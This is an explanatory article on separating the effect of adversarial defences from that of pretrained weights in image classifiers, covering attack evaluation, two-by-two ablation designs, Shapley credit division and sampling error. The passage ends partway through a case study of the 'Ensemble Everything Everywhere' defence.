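# Ablations of adversarial defences with and without pretrained weights: separating the effect of transfer learning from the effect of the defence

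## Adversarial defences, pretrained weights and the problem of credit

An adversarial defence is a method for keeping a machine-learning model accurate when an attacker alters its inputs. Most research on these defences concerns image classifiers, which assign pictures to classes such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers usually measure success by the percentage of test pictures that the defended classifier gets right under attack. Many start from pretrained weights, the numerical settings that a network acquired in earlier training on other data, and add the defence afterwards. A high score may then come from the defence, the earlier training, or the combination. To find out which, researchers run ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and measure what changes. In this case, they train the classifier with and without the defence, and with and without the pretrained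 weights.

### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated bound, so that a model misclassifies it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the limit on the change as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the natural input, x′ the altered one, D a measure of the distance between them and ε (epsilon) the bound. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class, so an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat.

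The bound is part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker usually wants any wrong answer and has complete knowledge of the network, including its weights, which researchers call white-box access. For images, the most common distance is the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") norm, the largest change to any single value in the picture, and the usual bound for small images is 8/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, which programs usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A bound of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere between 120 and 136. Such changes are hard to see, but the attacker can alter every pixel at once and choose the direction separately for each value.

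A robustness figure cannot be interpreted without the bound on the attacker's changes. Carlini and colleagues point out that at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. They concede that bounded pixel changes match real attackers poorly, but argue that the test is still useful because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail realistic ones too.

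Most of the experiments use three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) describes CIFAR-10 as having 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, but in 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the pretrained weights in this field come from training on ImageNet, and its customary perturbation bound is 4/255.

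### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and bound. Raising one usually lowers the other. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, and found that the most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images.

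Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, because calculating it exactly would require finding the worst permitted change to every image, which nobody can do for a large network in reasonable time. Random tests are a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Researchers therefore search for changes that cause failures, and a better search may lower the measured accuracy.

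The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It starts from the original picture, or from a random point close by. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, with respect to every pixel value; the gradient shows whether raising or lowering that value would make the answer worse. PGD moves every value a small step in the harmful direction and then pulls back any that have strayed outside the bound. In symbols,

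$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where x^t is the picture after t steps, y its true class, θ the network's weights, L the loss, α the step size and Π the operation that pulls values back.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons PGD can fail, its fixed step size and the usual choice of loss. When a network is extremely confident, that loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions, so a network can look robust only because of the scale of its outputs. To address these problems, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without tuning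 them to the defence: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a third gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. They propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence.

It is only a minimum because of gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients stop pointing towards adversarial examples, so gradient attacks fail even though the examples still exist. The problem was widespread in the early literature. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) traced the apparent robustness of seven out of nine defences at one conference to a form of it. Warning signs include a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one, or a single-step attack that beats one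 with many steps. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence can pass the five customary checks and still score well because of masking.

The stronger test is an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. Even these attacks are unreliable when the people who built the defence run them half-heartedly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the defences they took from leading conferences, although the inventors of almost all of them had already run adaptive attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut one defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% under AutoAttack to 11%. This matters for the division of credit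 because, if a defence masks gradients and the attack is weak, an ablation will show a large, repeatable but false benefit from the defence.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training: training on adversarial examples that one generates against the model as it learns. Mądry and colleagues state its objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

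The inner maximisation in the formula is an attack. For a picture x with true class y, it finds the change δ in the permitted set S (for instance, every change within 8/255) that makes the loss L as large as possible. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. It chooses the weights θ that make this worst loss, averaged over pictures from the data distribution D, as small as possible.

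Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so in practice several steps of PGD approximate the solution. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network and then updates its weights on the attacked images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates that this takes roughly ten times as much computation as normal training when the attack uses ten steps. The strength of the inner attack also matters, because a network trained only on weak attacks learns to resist only weak attacks.

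Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks in 2017. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images. Comparing a large defended network with a small one therefore mixes the effect of the defence with the effect of capacity, even without pretraining.

### What pretrained weights bring

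Training from scratch starts from random weights, while transfer learning adapts the weights of a network that has already learned some other task, usually one with far more data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* divides the network into a backbone that turns an image into a list of features and a final layer that turns those features into class probabilities. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights on the new task. Linear probing freezes the backbone and updates only the final layer, so any robustness in the features must come from the earlier training.

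That earlier training can be standard, using clean inputs, or robust, using adversarial ones. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes the hope that a large organisation could pay for robust pretraining once and license the model, so that everyone else inherits the robustness at little extra cost. This hope has some basis in the paper's simplified mathematical setting, where a model with standard pretraining cannot reach optimal robustness even with unlimited pretraining tasks, but an adversarially pretrained one can. The adversarially pretrained model may be less accurate on clean inputs. The setting is far from a photograph classifier, but the result shows that robustness can come from the starting weights, with no defence applied on the new task.

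### How credit goes astray

Suppose that a research group fine-tunes a network with ImageNet weights on CIFAR-10, using a new defence, and measures 60% robust accuracy. The best earlier models, which other groups trained from scratch with plain adversarial training, reach 55%. The group credits its defence with the five-point gain. But the new model differs from the earlier ones in both its initial weights and its defence, and the paper tested only the combination. Plain adversarial training from the same ImageNet weights might also have reached 60%, in which case the defence added nothing, or 63%, in which case it reduced robust accuracy. To find out, someone has to train that network and measure its robust accuracy.

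Machine learning researchers have long made this mistake. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list the failure to identify the sources of empirical gains among four bad habits of the field, and blame it partly on reviewers' taste for technical novelty. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021) calls it "bad credit assignment", where researchers credit a new architecture with a gain that came from data preparation or from better tuning of the training settings.

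In 2019, a method called TRADES reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, an apparent gain of eight points over plain adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that nearly all of this gain came from when training stopped, which had little to do with TRADES's new loss. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, an effect they named robust overfitting. Plain adversarial training scored 48.6% at the end of its run but 56.8% at its best point, level with TRADES. When they ran TRADES to the end, it fell to 49.4%. The best scores for both methods come from choosing the stopping point on the test images, which inflates the two alike.

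Losses in accuracy can be misattributed as easily as gains. Bunzel measured how much clean accuracy robust models lose. CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 lose an average of 12.0 points compared with the best undefended classifier of any design, but 7.6 compared with an undefended network of the same or a similar architecture. So more than a third of the apparent loss came from using an older or weaker network. The matched comparison is rough, because Bunzel found a published undefended score for exactly the same architecture for only 90 of the 186 models and used a similar architecture's score for nearly all the rest. Half the leaderboard lacks even this basic baseline, which suggests how rarely papers report the more demanding one, the same defence on the same network without pretrained weights.

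### What removing a part can show

The usual remedy is an ablation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical handbook for engineers, describes three patterns: removing a single component from the full system, adding components one at a time to a baseline, and swapping a component for a simpler counterpart. For a new defence on a pretrained network, the natural swap is plain adversarial training from the same weights. Carlini and colleagues also recommend ablation as a check on the attack. If researchers remove everything that is supposed to provide security and the network still looks robust when attacked, the attack is probably broken.

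An ablation measures a part's effect with the other parts present, and that effect may differ when the other parts change. For example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, that help it complete a sentence with the right name. Disabling the three main components lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because backup components took over. That test alone would have made the main components look nearly useless. Disabling all eleven main and backup components together lowered the preference by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 predicted by disabling each one separately and adding up the effects.

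Pretraining and a defence could overlap in a similar way. If pretrained weights already provide most of a defence's benefit, removing the defence from the pretrained network will reduce robustness very little, though the same defence might help a great deal when training starts from random weights. Conversely, a defence might work only because pretraining has produced good features for it to protect. Components can also interfere with each other. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that included adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. According to the statistics handbook, experiments that vary one factor at a time cannot detect interactions, because they never test the combinations where the effect would change.

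Pretraining is also difficult to ablate because a finished network has no separate component that holds the contribution of ImageNet. Ablating it requires retraining from random weights, which tests something different from removing part of a trained network. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reviews several studies in which removal and retraining led to conflicting conclusions, and reports its own case, in networks that label sequences, where the two results differed by roughly a factor of ten. In that case, removal had also cut a path that other parts of the network shared, and both losses were attributed to the removed component. A similar problem can arise with pretrained weights. A network trained from scratch may need more training, another learning rate or even another architecture to work at all, and each such change adds another possible cause of any difference in results.

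Lipton and Steinhardt want more ablations, but they call them "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method and note that the compute required can rule them out. Adversarial training takes ten times as much compute as normal training, so this is a good reason to skip ablations for very large models but a weak one for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Why the source of the gain matters

Someone who only wants to use one finished model on the task it was tested for doesn't need to know whether its robustness came from the defence or the pretrained weights. The robustness score is sufficient, provided the attack was strong enough. The source of the gain matters when someone wants to use the defence with another model or task.

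If the gain came from one particular set of pretrained weights, an engineer who applies the same defence to a different architecture, with different weights or none, should expect to lose it. The source of the gain matters even more when the data are unusual. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* names medical imaging and aerospace as fields where training images are scarce, and users in these fields have the most to gain from pretraining. But ImageNet consists of everyday photographs, and its features may suit X-ray or radar images badly. A hospital that reads of a five-point gain needs to know whether the defence would still provide it when the pretrained weights are a poor match for its images.

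Defences slow down training, and most reduce clean accuracy. If plain adversarial training from good weights works as well as a new defence, the user can skip the defence and spend the money on a better pretrained model. As pretrained models keep improving, a defence that mostly compensates for weak features will help less and less, while one that adds something of its own should keep helping.

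## The two-by-two comparison and what it can show

The smallest experiment that can separate the effect of a defence from that of pretrained weights has four runs. Researchers train one architecture from random weights and from pretrained weights, with and without the defence in each case, and attack all four networks in the same way. In the table below, R is robust accuracy. Its first index is 1 for pretrained weights and 0 for random weights, and its second is 1 with the defence and 0 without it.

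| | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | R₀₀ | R₀₁ |
| Pretrained weights | R₁₀ | R₁₁ |

A paper that tests only its finished system reports R₁₁. The usual ablation switches off the defence but keeps the pretrained weights, which adds R₁₀. Both results are for models with pretrained weights, so they can't show whether the defence would work as well in a model trained from random weights.

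### Effects and interaction

The table yields two effects of the defence: R₀₁ − R₀₀ from random weights and R₁₁ − R₁₀ from pretrained ones. It also yields two effects of pretraining: R₁₀ − R₀₀ without the defence and R₁₁ − R₀₁ with it. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of the defence differs between the two rows:

$$I = (R_{11}-R_{10})-(R_{01}-R_{00}) = R_{11}-R_{10}-R_{01}+R_{00}.$$

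Grouping the same four terms by column gives (R₁₁ − R₀₁) − (R₁₀ − R₀₀), so the interaction is also the amount by which the defence changes the effect of pretraining. We can't determine from the numbers alone which of the two helps the other. If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up. A positive value means that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that they overlap or interfere.

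In an invented example, R₀₀ = 0%, R₁₀ = 0%, R₀₁ = 30% and R₁₁ = 50%. The defence adds 30 points to a network with random weights and 50 to one with pretrained weights. Pretraining adds nothing without the defence and 20 points with it. The interaction is 50 − 0 − 30 + 0 = 20 points.

The defence's share of the final 50 points depends on whether it is added before or after pretraining. It gets credit for all 50 if it is added after, but only 30 if it is added before, with the other 20 going to pretraining. Both calculations are correct, so the inventor of a defence can report the larger figure without stating anything false.

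### Dividing the credit

A rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, removes the dependence on order by averaging over every order in which one could add the parts. Two parts have only two orders, so each share is the mean of two effects:

$$\phi_{\text{defence}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(R_{01}-R_{00})+(R_{11}-R_{10})\big],$$

$$\phi_{\text{pretraining}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(R_{10}-R_{00})+(R_{11}-R_{01})\big].$$

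The two shares add up to R₁₁ − R₀₀, the whole improvement over an undefended network with random weights, because R₀₁ and R₁₀ cancel. In the example, the defence's share is (30 + 50)/2 = 40 points and pretraining's is (0 + 20)/2 = 10. Each share equals the gain from that component alone plus half of the interaction.

Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, note that this is the only rule with four properties. A part that never changes the score gets nothing, interchangeable parts get equal shares, the shares sum to the total, and the shares for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the separate shares. They extended the rule to divide credit between a learning algorithm and its training data, because many papers attribute the entire performance gap between two algorithms to the algorithms. On three disease-prediction tasks, their method gave the random forest algorithm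 a positive value relative to logistic regression, although the random forest performed worse on the test data. The two results can disagree because the method also averages in how the algorithms perform when trained on smaller parts of the training data.

When an ablation removes one part at a time from the full system, the resulting drops need not sum to the total gain. In the invented example, removing the defence lowers the score by 50 points and removing pretraining lowers it by 20, so the drops sum to 70 points when the total gain is only 50. The drops can also sum to less than the total gain when parts can stand in for each other, as they did in GPT-2 small. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) notes that the Shapley value gives two interchangeable parts equal, non-zero credit even when removing either one has no effect. *ModelLens* (2026), which presents a system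 for choosing among machine-learning models, reports a milder case. A model's name and its written description each helped the system considerably alone but added little to each other, and removing one at a time obscured this overlap. Other ablations now report Shapley values too, including one in *SaSi* (2025), a paper on finding particles in electron-microscope images.

The Shapley value weights the two orders equally by convention. Suppose a fraction q of a defence's users start from pretrained weights. The average benefit of the defence across all users is then (R₀₁ − R₀₀) + qI, or 30 + 20q in the example. The Shapley share of 40 corresponds to q = ½. If nearly everyone fine-tunes, the average benefit is close to 50. A user who has already chosen pretrained weights needs only R₁₁ − R₁₀.

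The averaged split also hides the interaction. If R₁₀ were 10% and R₀₁ 40%, with the other two scores unchanged, the split would still be 40 and 10, even though the effects would now add up with no interaction. A paper should therefore report all four scores. Epidemiologists face the same problem when two exposures cause a disease together. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guideline, recommends a layout that shows the separate and joint effects so that readers can work out the interaction.

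### The floor effect

The two zeros in the example are realistic. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) trained a 56-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both from random weights and from weights they had pretrained on CIFAR-100. They attacked it with white-box PGD at a bound of 8/256. They tried several ways of fine-tuning the pretrained weights, and the table gives the robust accuracies for full fine-tuning.

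| Starting weights | Clean training on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| Standard pretraining | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Robust pretraining | 0.0% | 41.3% |

The interaction is 3.1 points for standard pretraining and 5.2 for robust pretraining. But when both undefended scores are zero, the formula reduces to R₁₁ − R₀₁, the gain from pretraining in the defended networks. Any pretraining that helps a defended network will then produce a positive interaction, so a positive value does not show that the defence and the pretrained weights work especially well together.

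Psychologists call this a floor effect. McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* defines it as a measurement problem in which performance has reached a minimum, so the researcher cannot measure an effect or a possible interaction. Pretraining may well have made the undefended network slightly harder to fool, but researchers can't measure the difference with an attack that succeeds on every image.

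Networks labelled "no defence" can still have robust accuracy above zero. When Davchev and colleagues froze most of the layers from robust pretraining and trained only the last layer or the last block on clean images, robust accuracy was 12.0% and 12.5% respectively. The label is misleading here, because the frozen layers had already been through adversarial training on CIFAR-100. Comparisons of robust pretraining with random weights should therefore treat the pretraining as a defence applied earlier.

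Away from the floor, the size and sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose, in another invented example, that R₀₀ = 20%, R₁₀ = 33.3%, R₀₁ = 50% and R₁₁ = 66.7%. Pretraining adds 13.3 points without the defence and 16.7 with it, a positive interaction of about 3.3 points. But pretraining multiplies accuracy by 1.67 without the defence and by only 1.33 with it, so the interaction is negative on a ratio scale. Pretraining doubles the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) in both cases, so there is no interaction on the odds scale.

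*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits a 1978 argument that a change of scale can remove any interaction in which the lines on a graph of the four scores don't cross. *Buy three but get only two* goes further and argues that the smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis is never interpretable. Domingue (2022) warns that a mismatch between the outcome scale and the statistical model can lead researchers to find interactions that don't exist. Points of accuracy are still a sensible default scale, because users care how many images the network gets right. But an interaction in points describes only the scores, and is weak evidence about how the network works.

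No rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove an interaction in which pretraining helps one column and harms the other. Davchev and colleagues found a small interaction of this kind in the same experiment. They also attacked each of their networks with PGD examples generated on a different network, a black-box attack that needs no access to the target's weights. Standard pretraining with full fine-tuning raised the undefended score from 12.6% to 14.9% but lowered the defended one from 82.1% to 79.9%, an interaction of −4.5 points. The white-box interaction for the same four networks had the opposite sign. They report only one score per network, and each change is about two points, so retraining could plausibly reverse either.

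If undefended networks score near zero under attack, researchers can repeat the attack at smaller bounds, where those networks still get some images right, or record the smallest change that fools each network on each image. They can also fill the "no defence" column with plain adversarial training, the natural baseline for a new defence, which puts all four scores well above zero. Even so, a defence that masks gradients in only one row can create a false interaction, so every defended network needs an equally thorough attack.

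### What pretraining brings with it

A clean two-by-two comparison measures the effect of pretraining as a whole. Loading pretrained weights changes several things at once, and each needs its own control.

| What pretraining adds | Control |
|---|---|
| More images | Pretrain on the target task's own training images only |
| More computation | Train for longer from random weights |
| Better-scaled weights | Draw random weights with the same mean and variance, layer by layer, as the pretrained ones |
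| Easier optimisation | Tune the from-scratch run separately and compare training loss as well as test accuracy |
| Learned features | Copy only some of the pretrained layers, or scramble the images so that learned shapes are useless |

Pretraining on only the target images keeps the two-stage procedure but removes the extra images. If the gain remains, the extra images can't have caused it. If the gain disappears, they probably mattered, though the reduced computation from shorter pretraining on a smaller dataset could also explain the difference.

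He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) provide the control for computation in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*. They trained networks to find objects in COCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs, and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards correct labels and well-placed boxes. After 180,000 training steps, a schedule typical of fine-tuning, the network with ImageNet weights scored 40.3 and the one from random weights scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, they scored 41.1 and 41.3. The shorter schedule alone would have suggested that pretraining gave a lasting gain of 3.5 points. Even with three times as many steps, the network trained from scratch saw far fewer images in total than the pretrained one, because pretraining had already gone through ImageNet's 1.28 million images about a hundred times.

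Later work broadly supports the point about schedules, but its final scores are more mixed. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) found a small remaining gap at a similar long schedule, 41.9 with ImageNet weights against 41.4 without. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) tested networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. These networks needed about 400 passes through the data from random weights and 100 from pretrained ones. Two established kinds of pretraining scored below the random baseline, while two newer kinds, MAE and BEiT, clearly beat it. So when a longer schedule is used as a control, whether it closes the gap depends on the kind of pretraining.

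The benefit of pretraining also depends on the amount of target data. With 10,000 COCO images, He and colleagues still found almost no difference, with scores of 26.0 with pretraining and 25.9 without. With 1,000 images, the scores were 9.9 and 3.5, and a separate search for better settings raised the from-scratch score only to 5.4. The from-scratch network had fitted its training images just as well, which suggests that it had too few images to generalise well rather than a problem with optimisation. Pretraining may therefore provide a benefit that extra training cannot replace on the small datasets where robust fine-tuning is most attractive.

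#### Scale without features

Pretrained weights also have a different spread of values from freshly drawn ones, and this can speed up training even if the network never uses the features. To isolate it, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, calculated the mean μ and variance σ² of the pretrained weights in each layer and drew new weights independently from a normal distribution with the same two values:

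$$w_{\ell} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\ell}, \sigma_{\ell}^{2}).$$

The new layer ℓ keeps the pretrained layer's scale but none of its features. On retinal photographs, training converged markedly faster from these scale-matched weights than from ordinary random ones. With 10,000 training images, ResNet-50 reached an area under the ROC curve (50% for guessing) of 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from scale-matched weights and 94.8% from pretrained weights. Scale-matched weights thus recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added. With 50,000 images, the scores were 95.3%, 95.5% and 95.7%, and differences that small could easily be noise.

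The same control failed in newer networks. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026) used it on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They measured the distance between generated and real scans, so lower scores are better. A model that works directly on pixels scored 41.27 from ordinary random weights, 62.64 from matched ones and 32.34 from ImageNet weights. In a model that works on compressed images, the gap between matched and ordinary random weights was larger, with scores of 51.45 and 19.05.

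Georgiou and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the specific weight values, not their distribution. That is likely for their models, but their control matches only the distribution's mean and variance, and drawing each weight independently may disrupt a default initialisation scheme that the designers had already tuned carefully. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer would preserve the exact set of values. The control is informative mainly when the matched weights train at least as well as ordinary ones. If they train worse, they are a bad starting point, and the result can't rule out that good scaling contributes to the benefit.

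#### Which features transfer

To find out which layers matter, Raghu and colleagues copied the pretrained weights up to a certain layer and left the rest random. The lowest layers gave most of the gain in training speed, and the first layer gave more than any other. They then replaced the first layer with synthetic striped filters that detect edges, using no pretrained weights, and got the same benefit. In a different kind of network, *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found that the first five of twelve blocks performed about as well as all twelve.

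Partial transfer introduces its own confound. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) showed that neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, so splitting a network between them can harm performance even when the copied features are useful. This harm appeared when the copied layers were frozen. When they were fine-tuned, transferring almost any number of layers could improve the result, so a partial-transfer experiment should normally train all the layers.

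In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the target images into square blocks, down to single pixels, and shuffled them. This preserves the colours but destroys the shapes that a pretrained network has learned to recognise. On photographs and clip art, the advantage of pretraining in final accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if it came from reusable features. Simple line drawings did not show this pattern. Pretrained networks trained at a fairly stable speed on every block size, while networks starting from random weights slowed drastically as the blocks shrank. Pretraining therefore has at least two benefits, reusable features and faster optimisation, which can vary independently.

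All of these controls come from research on unmodified images. Robust accuracy may respond differently, since the features that help a network recognise clean photographs can be the same ones an attacker exploits. The longer schedule is also harder to use with adversarial training, which is slow and eventually leads to robust overfitting. Researchers can reuse the designs of these controls on defended networks, but the numerical results don't carry over.

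### What to hold equal and what to tune

All four runs should use the same architecture, target training images, data augmentation, image size, bound, final attack and test images. If one run needs a change to work at all, the others should get it too. For example, fine-tuned object detectors commonly keep the normalisation statistics from pretraining, which a network with random weights doesn't have, so He and colleagues replaced the normalisation method in both arms. The pretrained networks improved with the change.

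The learning rate is different, because using the same value everywhere favours whichever arm it suits. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found that training from random weights generally worked best with higher learning rates and stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and used a different search range for those runs. Training from random weights also always benefited from more time, whereas fine-tuning didn't. On chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues saw fine-tuning fail to converge at a base learning rate of 0.1, so fixing that rate for both arms would have made pretraining look harmful.

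The tuning procedure should therefore be the same for all four runs. Each should get the same number of trials, a search range wide enough that the best value doesn't lie at its edge, and a schedule long enough for its score to level off. Every run should also use the same rule to choose its stopping point, based on robust accuracy on a separate validation set and never on the test images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tuned its settings for each configuration, and criticises earlier robustness benchmarks for using one combination of settings throughout. It also allowed separate learning rates for the pretrained backbone and the new final layer, which makes sense because only the new layer starts from random values. Raghu and colleagues used fixed standard settings, so their small gains from pretraining might have been larger or smaller with tuning.

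When tuning each network separately is impractical, a comparison that deliberately favours one of them can still be useful. With 35,000 COCO images, He and colleagues chose the best settings for the pretrained network and used them for the from-scratch one as well. Both networks scored 36.3. Because the settings favoured the pretrained network, this tie is stronger evidence that training from scratch can match pretraining. If the from-scratch network had lost, the experiment would have shown very little, since the settings could have been the cause.

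### Sampling error

A robust accuracy is a proportion, and its precision depends on how many images the researchers attacked. For a true accuracy p and n independent test images, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true value, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Strong attacks are slow, so researchers sometimes test only a small batch of images. With 128 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 4.4 points. The interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting four scores. The variances of independent scores add in either case, so the interaction's standard error is √4 = 2 times as large, about 8.8 points.

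| Test images | One score | One effect (two scores) | Interaction (four scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. With 128 images, an interaction must exceed roughly 17 points to be distinguishable from zero, which is more than most defences gain over their competitors. With the full 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the threshold falls to two points. Detecting an interaction of five points requires about 1,600 images.

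Scores near zero vary less, so the floor makes the interaction look more precise. In the invented example with scores of 0, 0, 30 and 50, the standard error with 128 images is about 6 points, because the formula assigns no error to the two zeros. This slightly understates the uncertainty, since an attack that succeeds on all 128 images is still compatible with a true robust accuracy of up to about 2%.

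#### Pairing the images

These figures assume that each network faces its own random sample of images. In practice all four usually face the same ones, and a paired analysis can take advantage of this. Some images are easy for every network and others hard for every network, and neither kind affects the comparison. Only images on which the networks disagree do. If b images fool only the second of two networks and c fool only the first, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

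$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

Suppose two networks score 52% and 50% on 10,000 images and disagree on 1,000 of them, with the better network right on 600 of those and the other right on 400. The difference is 2 points with a standard error of 0.32, less than half the 0.7 that an unpaired calculation gives. To estimate the interaction, researchers can score each network 1 or 0 on each image, compute R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀ for each image, and average the results. The standard error is the standard deviation of these per-image values divided by √n. This only works if the researchers keep the result for every image. These results take up very little storage and are well worth publishing.

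Pairing helps most when the networks make similar mistakes. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two networks fine-tuned from the same weights disagreed on fewer images than a fine-tuned network and one trained from random weights did. They tested clean images, but if the pattern holds under attack, pairing will add more precision when comparing two defences on the same pretrained weights than when comparing pretrained with random weights.

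#### Training seeds

More test images reduce the uncertainty about four particular networks, but a claim about a defence also covers the networks that retraining would produce. Accuracy varies somewhat with the seed, the number that determines the random initial weights, the order of the images and the random parts of data augmentation. If this variation has a standard deviation of one point, a single run in each cell adds an error of 2 points to the interaction, twice the sampling error from 10,000 images. The two errors combine to about 2.2 points. Testing on a million images would only reduce that total to about 2 points, while five seeds per cell would cut the part due to training to 0.9.

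Raghu and colleagues trained each configuration three times and found that scores could vary more between repeated runs than between random and pretrained weights. On chest X-rays, their ResNet-50 detected fluid in the lungs with a score of 88.34 ± 1.17 from random weights and 88.89 ± 1.66 from pretrained ones. Comparing a single run of each could have shown a clear advantage for either starting point.

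They also point out that one can repeat a pretrained run either by fine-tuning several times from one set of weights or by repeating the pretraining as well. They chose the first, as most people do. The resulting spread is right for a claim about those particular weights, which thousands of people may download. It is probably too small for a claim about ImageNet pretraining in general, because every repetition shares the chance effects of a single pretraining run, while each from-scratch run starts from new weights.

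## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: a from-scratch control that changed several things at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained classifiers without using adversarial training. Most of its networks started from ImageNet weights, so the paper included one trained from random weights to check that the defence didn't depend on pretraining. But that network differed from the others in at least six ways besides its starting weights. A later re-evaluation showed that stronger attacks removed most of the pretrained models' measured robustness, which raises doubts about the from-scratch result too.

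### How the defence works

The defence has three parts, all built into the classifier. It starts by making copies of the picture at different resolutions. It shrinks a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR picture to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, then enlarges each small version and stacks it with the original. Every copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and small random changes in contrast and colour. Each copy has three colour channels (red, green and blue), so the stack has twelve, and the network classifies all four copies together. The idea comes from the small involuntary movements of the human eye. The attacker can alter only the original picture, and adversarial changes usually consist of fine patterns, which shrinking averages away.

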